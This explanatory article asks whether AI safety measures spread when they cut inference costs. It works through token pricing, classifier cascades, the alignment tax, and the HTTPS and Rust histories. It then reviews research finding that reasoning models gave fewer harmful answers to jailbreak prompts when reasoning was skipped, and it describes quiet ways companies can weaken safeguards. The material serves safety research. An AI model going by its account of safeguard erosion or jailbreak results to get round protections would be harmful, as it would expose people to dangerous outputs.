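# Which AI safety measures get adopted when they also cut the cost of running a model

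## What makes a safety measure cheap or expensive to run?

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use several kinds of safety measures. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen conversations, and in some products send risky questions to a weaker model. Some of these measures add to the cost of every answer, some add almost nothing, and a few make answers cheaper. A company that serves millions of requests a day has reason to prefer the cheaper measures, so those that save money might spread more reliably than those that cost money. The same wish to save might also lead companies to weaken them later. No published study appears to compare the adoption of safety measures with what they cost to run. The evidence consists of experiments and a few company case histories, and interpreting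 it requires some idea of which parts of running a model cost money.

Cost here means inference cost, also called serving cost, which is the cost of running a trained model to answer requests. Companies also spend heavily on training, which produces the model, but they pay for training once per model and for inference on every request.

### How companies price a request

Language models process text in tokens, units of roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's price list for developers. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits it up. Anthropic's newer tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, so two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts for the same page.

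The input to a request includes the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the developer. A reasoning model then produces a chain of thought, which is text for its own use, followed by the answer. Output costs more than input mainly because the model can process input tokens all at once but has to produce output tokens one after another. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. For the older GPT-5.2, output cost eight times as much as input.

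The chain of thought is relatively expensive to run. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the company bills reasoning tokens as output even though the customer cannot see them, and that one request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In the guide's sample record, a request with 75 input tokens led to 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. Developers can influence the amount through the reasoning effort setting, which runs from "none" to "xhigh" and defaults to "medium" on GPT-5.5.

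Much of the input repeats from one request to the next. Developers may send thousands of words of instructions with every request, and each new turn of a conversation includes the earlier ones. Caching lets the company store the processed form of this text and reuse it. In the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, so caching saves money from the first reuse.

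### The formula and a worked example

Put together, these elements give a simple formula:

cost of a request = (input tokens × input price) + ((reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price) + cost of safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens, 4,000 reasoning tokens and 500 answer tokens costs $0.01 for the input and $0.1125 for the output, or $0.1225 before any safeguard. The reasoning tokens account for $0.10 of that total. The table shows how several changes would affect it. Anthropic reported the two safeguard overheads, 23.7% and about 1%, for successive versions of its system for screening conversations.

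| Change to the example request | Cost | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.1225 | |
| Half as much reasoning | $0.0725 | −41% |
| All input read from the cache | $0.1135 | −7% |
| Safeguard with 23.7% overhead | $0.1515 | +$0.029 |
| Safeguard with 1% overhead | $0.1237 | +$0.001 |

The heavier safeguard adds about three cents per request, so at a million such requests a day it would cost about $29,000 daily, compared with about $1,200 for the lighter one. The shorter reasoning saves more than the heavier safeguard costs, so a company that made both changes would pay about nine cents per request, 27% less than at the start.

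The proportions shift with the kind of request. The example request would cost three cents with 300 reasoning tokens and 77 cents with 30,000. Input makes up more of the cost in long working sessions. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.705, including a charge for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the cost falls by about a quarter, to $0.525.

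These are all list prices, which only roughly indicate cost. They include a margin that companies do not normally publish, and they change for commercial reasons. OpenAI described its 2026 price for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional, and *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of Anthropic's strongest models, lists a price a fifth lower than the previous version's. List prices help compare one part of a bill with another, but they do not show how much a company saves when it changes a safeguard.

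### Four ways to change the bill

Safety measures affect the cost of running a model by shortening the output, replacing an expensive check with a cheap one, changing which model answers, or moving the work into training.

Output is often the largest part of the cost of running a model, and a developer can shorten it by lowering the reasoning effort or capping the number of tokens. A more selective method is early exit, in which software ends the chain of thought sooner than the model would. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning methods, describes an example called DEER. It looks for words such as "wait", which often mark the point where a model starts to reconsider, and substitutes a phrase such as "final answer" to draw out a tentative answer. If the model's confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold, the answer goes to the user. Otherwise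 the model returns to the turning point and continues reasoning. Other methods end the reasoning when further steps yield little new information, when a token budget runs out, or when a small network predicts from the model's internal state that the current answer is correct. Researchers built these methods to save computation. Their stopping signals track correctness or computation used, not harm, so only experiments can show whether they affect safety.

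The cost of a check depends mostly on how much text it covers and how large the checking model is. Suppose a second model, as expensive as the first, reads the whole exchange of 6,500 tokens and returns a one-word verdict. At $5 per million tokens, this adds $0.0325, or 27% of the original cost. A small model at $0.10 per million tokens, the November 2026 price of Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts of this length, could read the same text for $0.00065, about 0.5% of the original cost. This is why a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or replies as allowed or not, is usually smaller than the model it protects. A probe is an even smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The main model computes these numbers anyway while answering, so no model has to process the text a second time.

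Companies can also combine checks in a cascade, where a cheap check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs *a*, the expensive check costs *b*, and the cheap check flags a fraction *f* of requests, the average cost is *a* + *f* × *b*. With the two readers just described and 5% of traffic flagged, the average is about $0.0023 per request, or just under 2%. However, the expensive check never runs on a harmful exchange that the cheap one misses.

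Changing which model answers requires a router, software that decides where each request goes. Yue and colleagues list routing among the ways to make reasoning cheaper. A company can also use a router for safety by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which is called fallback. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, the example request costs $0.049, which is 60% less. The total saving may still be small. If the company diverts 1% of its traffic, it saves 0.6% on average, before paying for whatever flags the requests.

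Moving the work into training removes a recurring cost. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early study from Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got helpful and often harmless behavior from a plain language model by placing a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations before each request. At $5 per million tokens, the prompt's roughly 6,100 tokens would add three cents to every request, about as much as the heavier safeguard in the table. They would also fill about three quarters of the 8,192 tokens that the models in the study could take in at once. Caching would remove most of the expense, but the prompt would still take up that space. The researchers instead used context distillation, which trains the model to make its predictions without the prompt as close as possible to its predictions with it, by minimizing the KL divergence between the two probability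 distributions. The company can then leave the prompt out.

Training can even let a company run a smaller model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that this training made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

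### Alignment tax and its negative case

Researchers call such costs the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. The idea began with delay, in *aligning adds time* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project to build an aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intend, would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less, than a project that had the same ideas and computing resources but cut every corner. The argument drew on other kinds of engineering, such as NASA software that was almost free of bugs at a hundred times the cost per line of code. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Another account of the term's origin, *pop culture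 alignment research and taxes*, counts delay, expense and lower performance as forms of the tax.

Askell and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for lost ability. Their long prompt lowered the scores of small models on tasks such as coding but left those of large models roughly unchanged, so large models had little or no tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, expressed lost ability as a serving cost. If an aligned model needs T% more computation at inference to perform as well as the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the additional answers, as in the two-answer case, would give 30%.

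The alignment tax can also be negative. Leike mentions that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), by the technology company AE Studio, uses the term for a system whose alignment properties make it more capable, and points out that the finished GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the raw model underneath it. Some authors call this an alignment windfall. One reader objected in the comments that alignment still adds to the running cost, because an agent that checks whether an action is ethical as well as effective takes slightly longer than one that checks only whether it is effective.

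Much of this disagreement comes from using different baselines. A cascade costs far less than having a large model read everything, but more than no screening. Context distillation is cheaper than a long prompt and costs the same per request as no prompt. Only shorter output or a cheaper model can make a system cheaper to run than an unprotected one. A company therefore has a financial reason to adopt a cascade only if it already screens its traffic.

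### Costs outside the formula

A measure that is cheap to run can still be expensive to develop. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, the model OpenAI trained from human feedback, cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Development costs do not grow with traffic. If a company spent a million dollars to eliminate the three-cent safeguard overhead in the example, it would recover the money after about 34 million requests. A large service would reach that number quickly, but a small one might never reach it.

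A safety measure that delays a model's release costs the company revenue from customers who would already pay to use the model. According to Leike, alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, once the team could reuse data and code.

The cost of wrong refusals is harder to estimate. When a safeguard wrongly flags a harmless request (a false positive), the company may lose the customer, but it can spend less on that request because a refusal takes few tokens. Blocking the example request before the model starts saves nearly all of the twelve cents. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose conservative safeguards got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and reached more users. The products also differed in other ways, and Leike treats the case only as a correlation.

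### What counts as adoption and what counts as erosion

A company has adopted a safety measure when the measure runs by default in a public product. The extent of adoption is the number of users it covers. Research papers and optional tools therefore don't count as adoption. For example, OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model, but developers have to choose to call it, and the fact that it is free doesn't show how many do. Similarly, offering a low reasoning effort option doesn't mean that shorter reasoning has spread, and a change in the default setting would be better evidence. Companies seldom publish user counts for individual safeguards, so the best available evidence is often the list of products or subscription plans in which a safeguard runs.

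None of this shows why a company adopted a measure. It may have adopted a money-saving measure because a regulator asked for it, or cited safety when it wanted to reduce its computing bill. What a company did is separate evidence from the reason it gave, and is usually easier to check.

Erosion means that a company withdraws a safety measure, or keeps it in name while it protects less. Outsiders can usually notice a withdrawal, but they may not notice if a company raises the score at which a classifier flags a request, screens only a sample of conversations, or applies quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs more cheaply. A company can also cut costs without erosion, for example by switching to a classifier that costs a tenth as much, catches the same share of harmful requests and flags no more harmless ones. Showing erosion requires measuring the protection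 before and after the change on comparable tests, preferably with people actively trying to get past the safeguard.

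## Should we expect safety measures that save money to spread?

A company does not have to care about safety to adopt a safety measure that saves it money. This is the main reason to expect such measures to spread, and some people who want safer AI have adopted a strategy of finding them and telling companies about them. Others who want safer AI doubt that this strategy adds much safety. Both sides rely mostly on reasoning about incentives, but the histories of web encryption, programming languages and energy efficiency provide a rough test.

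### The case for alignment windfalls

Supporters define an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and also to leave the company better off financially within 3 to 12 months. A measure that attracts customers can qualify even if it doesn't reduce the cost of running the model. The usual example is training from human feedback, which costs money up front but produces a model that customers prefer.

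Most startups fail, but together they try many ways to make a profit, and competition in AI makes any cost that brings no quick return look like waste. But companies can only choose among the options they know about. A young company tends to make small improvements to what already works, and if it discovers a profitable safety method, it has reason to keep the method secret. University researchers would publish such a method, but they often lack the computing power to find it. A measure that pays for itself could therefore go unused for years.

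On this view, outsiders can influence companies in two ways. They can change what is profitable, for example through regulation that makes unsafe products expensive, or through customers who reward safety, as Volvo's did when it advertised its crumple zones and airbags. They can also find windfalls and show companies that they work in a real product. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, offers itself as an example. Its software breaks a research question into small steps that people can inspect, and the company says its customers want this because their reputations depend on accurate answers. Elicit has an interest in presenting its product this way, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

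AE Studio makes a stronger claim, arguing for a negative alignment tax rather than a tax of zero. It expects companies to build ever more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, because so much money is at stake. Adoption of a safety method that costs nothing would still depend on goodwill, but competition would force companies to adopt one that made their models more capable.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes this argument to US policymakers and compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed its lightweight design as naive, but air forces around the world bought it because it performed well in combat, whether or not they accepted its designers' theories. The essay also lists ten research results in which alignment-related techniques improved performance.

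These results only weakly support the idea that safety measures save money on each request. Several techniques add computation, such as running a second model to correct the first one's answers or having a model check its own reasoning. Four of the ten concern accuracy on mathematics, commonsense or planning problems rather than avoiding harm. AE Studio accepts that some alignment techniques will have a positive alignment tax.

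### Would companies adopt these measures anyway?

If a measure pays for itself, companies may adopt it without encouragement. Promoting it would then add little safety, and the same effort might achieve more if it went into a costly measure that no company would otherwise use.

Supporters of windfalls reply that companies do not know about every profitable option. If a company would have discovered a method in three years, but a published demonstration leads it to adopt the method after one, the demonstration has added two years of protection. That could matter a great deal in a fast-moving industry. The strength of this reply depends on the method. A large AI company already knows that shorter answers use less computing power, but it might not know that a particular way of shortening them also makes the model safer.

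A company may also pass over a safety measure that pays for itself because another project would earn more. Suppose a safety project costs $1 million and saves $1.2 million, while the same engineers could build a feature that brings in $3 million. Choosing the safety project would leave the company $1.8 million worse off than building the feature. One critic of the negative-tax argument similarly argued that an alignment method still carries a tax if the company knows a more cost-effective way to improve its model's capabilities. AE Studio answers that some alignment methods may turn out to be the most cost-effective way to gain certain abilities. That is possible, but researchers would have to show it for each method.

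### Could a company keep the savings without the safety?

A safety measure that saves money may spread in a less safe form, because a company that adopts it for the savings has no particular reason to preserve the safety benefit. In training from human feedback, for example, the company decides what its raters should reward. It can ask them to prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, or only answers that are helpful, and either version produces a more useful model than skipping this training. Similarly, an AI agent that reviews its plans before acting can check whether a plan is effective, affordable and ethical, and the company could remove the ethical check while keeping the others.

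AE Studio responds by distinguishing techniques that companies can use for either safety or commercial gain from techniques that inherently improve both. It hopes that an AI system designed to give weight to other people's interests would be safer and also better at cooperating with them. If the safety property itself produced the commercial benefit, a company could not remove the property and keep the benefit. This example is still speculative, but the distinction is useful for judging any money-saving measure, because if a company can get the saving without the protection, the saving gives it no reason to keep the protection.

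A company that keeps a money-saving safety measure in place still has to decide how to spend the savings. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each competitor divides its spending between safety, which affects the probability of a disaster, and performance, which affects how well it does against its rivals. A summary of the model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that more capable systems may be more expensive to make safe. In a race like this, a company could spend everything it saved on a more capable model. If that model was harder to make safe, the company could end up with a riskier product despite adopting the safety measure.

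The saving could also have the opposite effect. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a responsible developer spends more on safety as it becomes more capable, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it. According to the essay, this effect is likely to be weaker in practice because technical advances soon reach competitors. Which effect is larger depends on how the company sets its priorities.

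### When does cost decide what companies adopt?

In Redwood Research's model, a developer faces a tradeoff between an AI system's safety and its usefulness, and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. Safety can improve in two ways. Researchers can invent measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade the developer to accept a larger loss. In both cases, the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

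The model implies that even a company unwilling to spend anything on safety may adopt a measure that saves money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that measure A prevents 20 harmful incidents a year and adds 1% to a company's costs, while measure B prevents 30 and adds 3%. A company willing to spend 1% would choose A, and one willing to spend 4% would choose both. Measure C prevents only five incidents but reduces costs by 1%. A company unwilling to spend anything would still adopt C, and if it put the saving toward A, it would prevent 25 incidents at no net cost. But usefulness depends on the quality of the product as well as the computing bill, so if C made the AI's answers noticeably worse, it could reduce usefulness more than A or B.

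According to Redwood Research, the model works well when the people pushing for safety judge safety correctly and can choose which measures the company adopts. This would apply to a careful developer that feels forced to move quickly because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It would also apply if well-informed, hard-to-replace employees negotiated for changes up to some total cost, because they know which measures work and can check whether the company has kept its promises.

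The link between cost and adoption weakens when the pressure comes from people with less information or different priorities. A company that wants to calm public criticism will choose the cheapest way to do it. A regulator has to specify measures in advance, defend them against lobbying and be able to verify them from outside. If inspectors could easily verify measure B but not measure A, the company might adopt B and ignore A, even if B cost three times as much. Cost would still affect which measures were politically feasible, but so would how easy they were to explain and who supported them.

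Redwood Research thinks this kind of outside pressure is plausibly more important than the simpler case where cost decides. Its essay offers reasoning rather than data on what companies have done. If it is right, some expensive measures will spread because a regulator or the public demands them, and some cheap, effective ones will not because nobody outside the company knows to ask for them.

### Can expensive measures survive on a few risky tasks?

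Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that if most of the danger lies in a small fraction of tasks, a company can use very expensive protection for those tasks and ordinary protection elsewhere. This is a reply to the usual argument against expensive safety measures, which is that a company that pays for them will lose customers to a cheaper competitor. According to Gooen, that argument assumes the company applies the measures to everything.

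Suppose all tasks normally cost the same, and a measure multiplies the cost of a fraction *p* of them by *k*. The total cost then rises by *p* × (*k* − 1). Making 1% of tasks ten times as expensive raises the total by 0.01 × 9, or 9%. In Gooen's example, making 0.1% of tasks a hundred times as expensive raises it by 9.9%. The extra money could pay for several rounds of checking, or for a different model that the company had examined much more thoroughly.

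The result depends on how much the risky tasks cost before the measure is applied. If they make up only 1% of tasks but are long enough to account for 10% of the company's spending, making them ten times as expensive raises total spending by 90%. Spending also rises if the company applies the measure to harmless tasks by mistake. If it includes four harmless tasks for every risky one, and all of them have average costs, the measure covers 5% of tasks instead of 1% and raises total spending by 45%. A risky task that the company fails to recognize gets no extra protection.

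Gooen suggests designing work so that the risky steps are easy to separate, much as companies give only a few employees direct access to the bank account. Cascades apply a similar idea to screening. Gooen concedes that separating risky steps would fail if risk were spread widely across ordinary tasks, but does not expect it to be.

Gooen also predicts that customers would choose much more expensive and reliable agents for some of their most important work. That seems likely when the customer would suffer from a mistake, as with a company moving a large database, but much less likely when the danger is to other people. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will not pay extra for a model that is better at refusing, so in such cases the company providing the model would have to apply the safety measure itself and bear the cost.

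### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so that other people on the network can't read or change a page on its way to the user. Many website operators once avoided it because they thought encryption needed a lot of computing power. By 2010 this was no longer true. In January of that year, Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail without adding any machines. According to ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a write-up of a talk on Google's work, encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on Google's public-facing servers and less than 2% of network overhead.

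Most websites did not switch to encryption even though its computing costs were low. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that 55–70% of browser page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. Much of the remaining expense and work came from certificates, which let a browser verify which site it has reached. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate for a single site. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one and had to repeat the work every year or so. Before 2015, operators failed to renew about 20% of trusted certificates on time.

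A lower price alone did not solve the problem either. The seller StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but charged to cancel them. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, combined free certificates with software that obtained and renewed them automatically. Aas and colleagues, who created the service, argue that automation made certificates cheap enough to give away, and that automation was more practical without payments.

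Encryption then spread quickly. In Google Chrome, HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt. ISRG's director gives a higher starting point of 39% (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*), so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is large with either starting point.

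Free certificates seem to have mattered less for popular websites than for others. Most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had not used HTTPS before, but among adopters that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019, 75% had previously had a certificate from another provider. Many popular sites had evidently been willing to pay, and the free service only made their protection cheaper. Hosting companies such as Wix and Squarespace turned on HTTPS for all their customers, so some website owners did not make the decision themselves.

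Browsers also began to label unencrypted pages as insecure, which gave website owners a reason to switch besides price and convenience. The available figures do not separate the effect of the labels from that of free certificates.

The spread of HTTPS largely stopped after 2020, even though the remaining public sites could get certificates for free. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that switching was not especially hard for many of them, but they had not paid attention to it. Google responded with more pressure. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before making an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

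HTTPS became almost free, but it did not save most websites money, so its history is better evidence about removing costs than about creating savings. The computing it needed became cheap at least five years before most websites used encryption, and it spread rapidly only after the price and the manual work had also fallen. Similarly, a low serving cost may not be enough to get AI companies to adopt a safeguard that still takes a lot of work to install.

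### Memory-safe code in Android

Google's experience with the Android operating system is closer to a true windfall. Programs written in C and C++ often contain memory-safety flaws, which let them read or change parts of a device's memory they should not touch. Attackers can use these flaws to take control of the device. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by checking the code before it runs. Google adopted Rust for security, but Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, calls its effect on development speed the "biggest surprise".

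At Google, changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than changes in C++, and changes of similar size needed about 20% fewer revisions. Google also had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

The comparison is fairly careful, since Vander Stoep looked at changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. But nobody assigned the languages at random, and developers may have chosen Rust for easier work. The figures also leave out the cost of training staff and adapting Android to a new language. Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as the older code. The Rust estimate is based on a single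 flaw in about five million lines, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, though the difference is clearly large.

Google started using Rust before it discovered the savings, so they could not have been its original reason. It added very little Rust code from 2020 to 2022, but by 2024 it was adding about as much Rust as C++, and in the first nine months of 2025 slightly more. The improvement in review times became much larger between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep thinks may reflect growing experience with the language. The savings may help explain why Google is now extending Rust to other software, and Vander Stoep cites both security and productivity as reasons.

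This supports the claim that companies can overlook safety measures that would benefit them. It also suggests that someone may have to adopt a measure for safety before anyone learns that it saves money. Google also didn't treat Rust as a reason to remove its older protections. The one serious flaw in the Rust code never reached a public release, and another Android safeguard would have prevented attackers from exploiting it.

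### The energy-efficiency gap

Economists have for decades studied the energy-efficiency gap, the difference between the energy-saving investments that seem to pay for themselves and those that people actually make. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information Programs for Technology Adoption*, studied American factories that had received government-sponsored energy audits. The auditors told each factory which projects would save money, but the factories carried out only about half of them. Their choices implied that they wanted an investment to return 50–100% a year.

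Lack of information cannot fully explain these decisions, because the factories had just received it. Managers may have been short of time or cash, or may have had better uses for both. In other settings, the person who pays does not receive the savings. A landlord who insulates an apartment, for example, may only reduce the tenant's heating bill. AI companies can face a similar problem if a safety team has to pay for a measure from its own budget while another department benefits from the lower computing bill.

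Some economists doubt that the gap is as large as it looks, because engineers' forecasts may overstate the savings and ignore the inconvenience. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested this with about 30,000 Michigan households eligible for free insulation and similar improvements through a federal program. They encouraged a random group to apply and then compared energy use. The improvements cost about twice as much as the energy they saved, and the forecasts had predicted more than three times the actual savings. At least for these homes, declining to pay for such work would have been a sound financial decision. The result does not settle the question for factories, where the costs and technologies are different.

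The dispute is a reason to be cautious about safety measures that appear to save money in a laboratory. A company that does not adopt one may have overlooked the benefit, or may have found that the benefit disappears in a real product.

### Predictions for AI companies

If savings drive adoption, money-saving safety measures should become the default at many AI companies, including those that show little interest in safety. They should also spread without a new law or a public scandal, while costly measures remain limited to a few companies. If companies also overlook such savings, adoption should increase after someone publishes a method or makes it easy to install. If companies were already using the method privately, promoting it made little difference.

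If the objection is right that companies keep only the savings, a company will probably switch once it finds a way to save as much without the protection, and the protection will weaken. Measures whose savings depend on the protection itself will probably last longer.

If outside pressure matters more than cost, we should expect companies to adopt some expensive measures soon after incidents, lawsuits or new rules, and to favor measures that outsiders can see and verify. We should also expect them to adopt cheap measures more slowly when outsiders can't see them. By Gooen's argument, expensive measures can also survive without such pressure if companies can limit them to a small share of their spending.

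Judging by the dispute over energy efficiency, companies will ignore measures with modest savings, and some savings will shrink when companies measure them in real use. A company that withdraws a supposedly money-saving measure after a trial may have found that the savings shrank, or it may be neglecting a real saving. Researchers would need the company's costs before and after the trial to tell which.

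## Is a model safer when it reasons less?

Shorter reasoning is the clearest candidate for a safety measure that saves money. The chain of thought accounted for about four fifths of the cost of the example request, and in several experiments open models gave fewer harmful answers when they reasoned less. But they also became much worse at hard problems, and in other experiments extra reasoning made models safer.

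### How early exit decides when to stop

Reasoning models often keep reasoning after they have found an answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, studied five open models and found that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Early-exit methods remove some of these extra tokens by stopping the model when they detect a certain signal. Recent methods differ mainly in the signal they use, which can be the model's confidence in a trial answer, repetition in the reasoning, or a pattern in the model's internal activations.

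PUMA, the method that Min and colleagues developed, combines repetition with confidence. A small model compares each reasoning step with the one before it. When two steps are close enough in meaning, the software asks the main model for a trial answer, lets the reasoning continue until the next repetition, and asks again. It ends the reasoning if the two answers agree, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and the second is at most 0.03 less confident. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens of its answer:

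confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 has a confidence of about 0.96, so the reasoning would continue. If the model is still repeating itself after 50 steps, PUMA uses a cruder fallback and accepts a confidence of only 0.8. In most cases where this fallback ended the reasoning early, the model would have got the answer wrong anyway.

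PUMA reduced the number of tokens by 26.2% on average without lowering accuracy. For the example request, cutting the output by that much would save about three cents, as much as the more expensive of the two safeguards costs. The repetition check matters because a model can be confident before it has finished exploring. When Min and colleagues removed the check and asked for a trial answer after every step, one model's token reduction rose from 35.6% to 46.0%, but its accuracy fell by four percentage points. Frequent trial answers also take time. In their speed test, DEER, the confidence-based method described earlier, made both models slower than they were with full reasoning, while PUMA made them 1.28 and 1.40 times as fast.

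Methods that read internal activations avoid trial answers altogether. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, trained a small add-on to predict, at every token, whether the final answer has already appeared. The reasoning ends when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This shortened reasoning by 14–55% on average across four tests and cut the average wait on a set of math problems from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The "8B" means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

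*NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. The software finds neurons whose activity peaks as reasoning ends, then checks for the same pattern in new requests. A strong match ends the reasoning, while a weaker one only blocks words that tend to start another round of checking. The method saved 22–28% of tokens, depending on the model.

The largest reported saving comes from *SPECEXIT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent. It builds on a common way of speeding up models, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. The researchers also trained the draft model to estimate how far the reasoning had progressed. On a set of school math problems, this made one model's output 66% shorter and its answers up to 2.5 times as fast as with an ordinary draft model, though accuracy fell from 79.3%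 to 75.3%. On competition math, the same model's output fell by about as much, but another model's fell by only 10% and its answers took slightly longer.

None of these four papers includes harmful requests in its main experiments, which cover mathematics, science, coding and logic, so the results cannot show whether early exit makes a model safer or less safe. The stopping signals may also work differently outside the subjects they were developed on. When Nagle and colleagues trained their add-on only on coding problems and tested it on science questions, it removed just 4% of the reasoning.

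### What happened when researchers changed the length

A more direct test is to make a model reason more or less and count its harmful answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAFECHAIN* with smaller versions of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one condition they gave the model an empty chain of thought, so it had to answer at once. In another they filled the chain of thought with a single sentence saying that the request needed little thought. To produce extra reasoning, they waited for the model to signal that it had finished reasoning and replaced that signal with a word such as "Wait", up to ten times or until the model had written 10,000 tokens.

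The evaluation used 310 plainly harmful requests from the StrongReject test and 250 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An automatic classifier labeled each response as safe or unsafe. In an earlier check, its labels matched human judgments in 88% of cases.

| R1 version and test | Default | No reasoning | One short thought | Extra reasoning |
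| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, harmful requests | 19.2% safe | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 1.5B, jailbreaks | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| 32B, harmful requests | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 32B, jailbreaks | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| 70B, harmful requests | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| 70B, jailbreaks | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Skipping reasoning was the safest or joint safest option in every row, but extra reasoning was also safer than the default, so length alone cannot explain the results. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with no chain of thought falls back on the refusals it learned earlier, while a model with a very long one has time to reconsider an unsafe plan. Extra reasoning often helped only slightly against jailbreaks, and it made the 14B model slightly less safe on two stricter measures. It is also expensive. At the Claude Opus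 5 price used earlier, 10,000 reasoning tokens would cost 25 cents.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of skipping reasoning, because the classifier judged the chain of thought together with the answer. A response could count as unsafe because of its reasoning even if the model then refused. When Jiang and colleagues judged the two parts separately, 22.4% of responses to the plainly harmful requests combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. But 36.5% of the answers were themselves unsafe, compared with 5% or less without reasoning, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

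*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect in the same direction for Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off. The paper tested three of them in both modes on 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model.

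Turning off reasoning thus prevented about a quarter of the 32B model's harmful answers, but nearly all of R1's. Counting unsafe reasoning explains little of this gap, because few responses to the jailbreaks combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. The models themselves probably differ, so a company could not assume that a result from R1 would hold for its own model. Small differences also deserve caution, because when Mao and colleagues ran another test with 250 of these jailbreaks, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on gave harmful answers to 35.2%, six percentage points fewer than in the larger test.

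### How reasoning leads to a harmful answer

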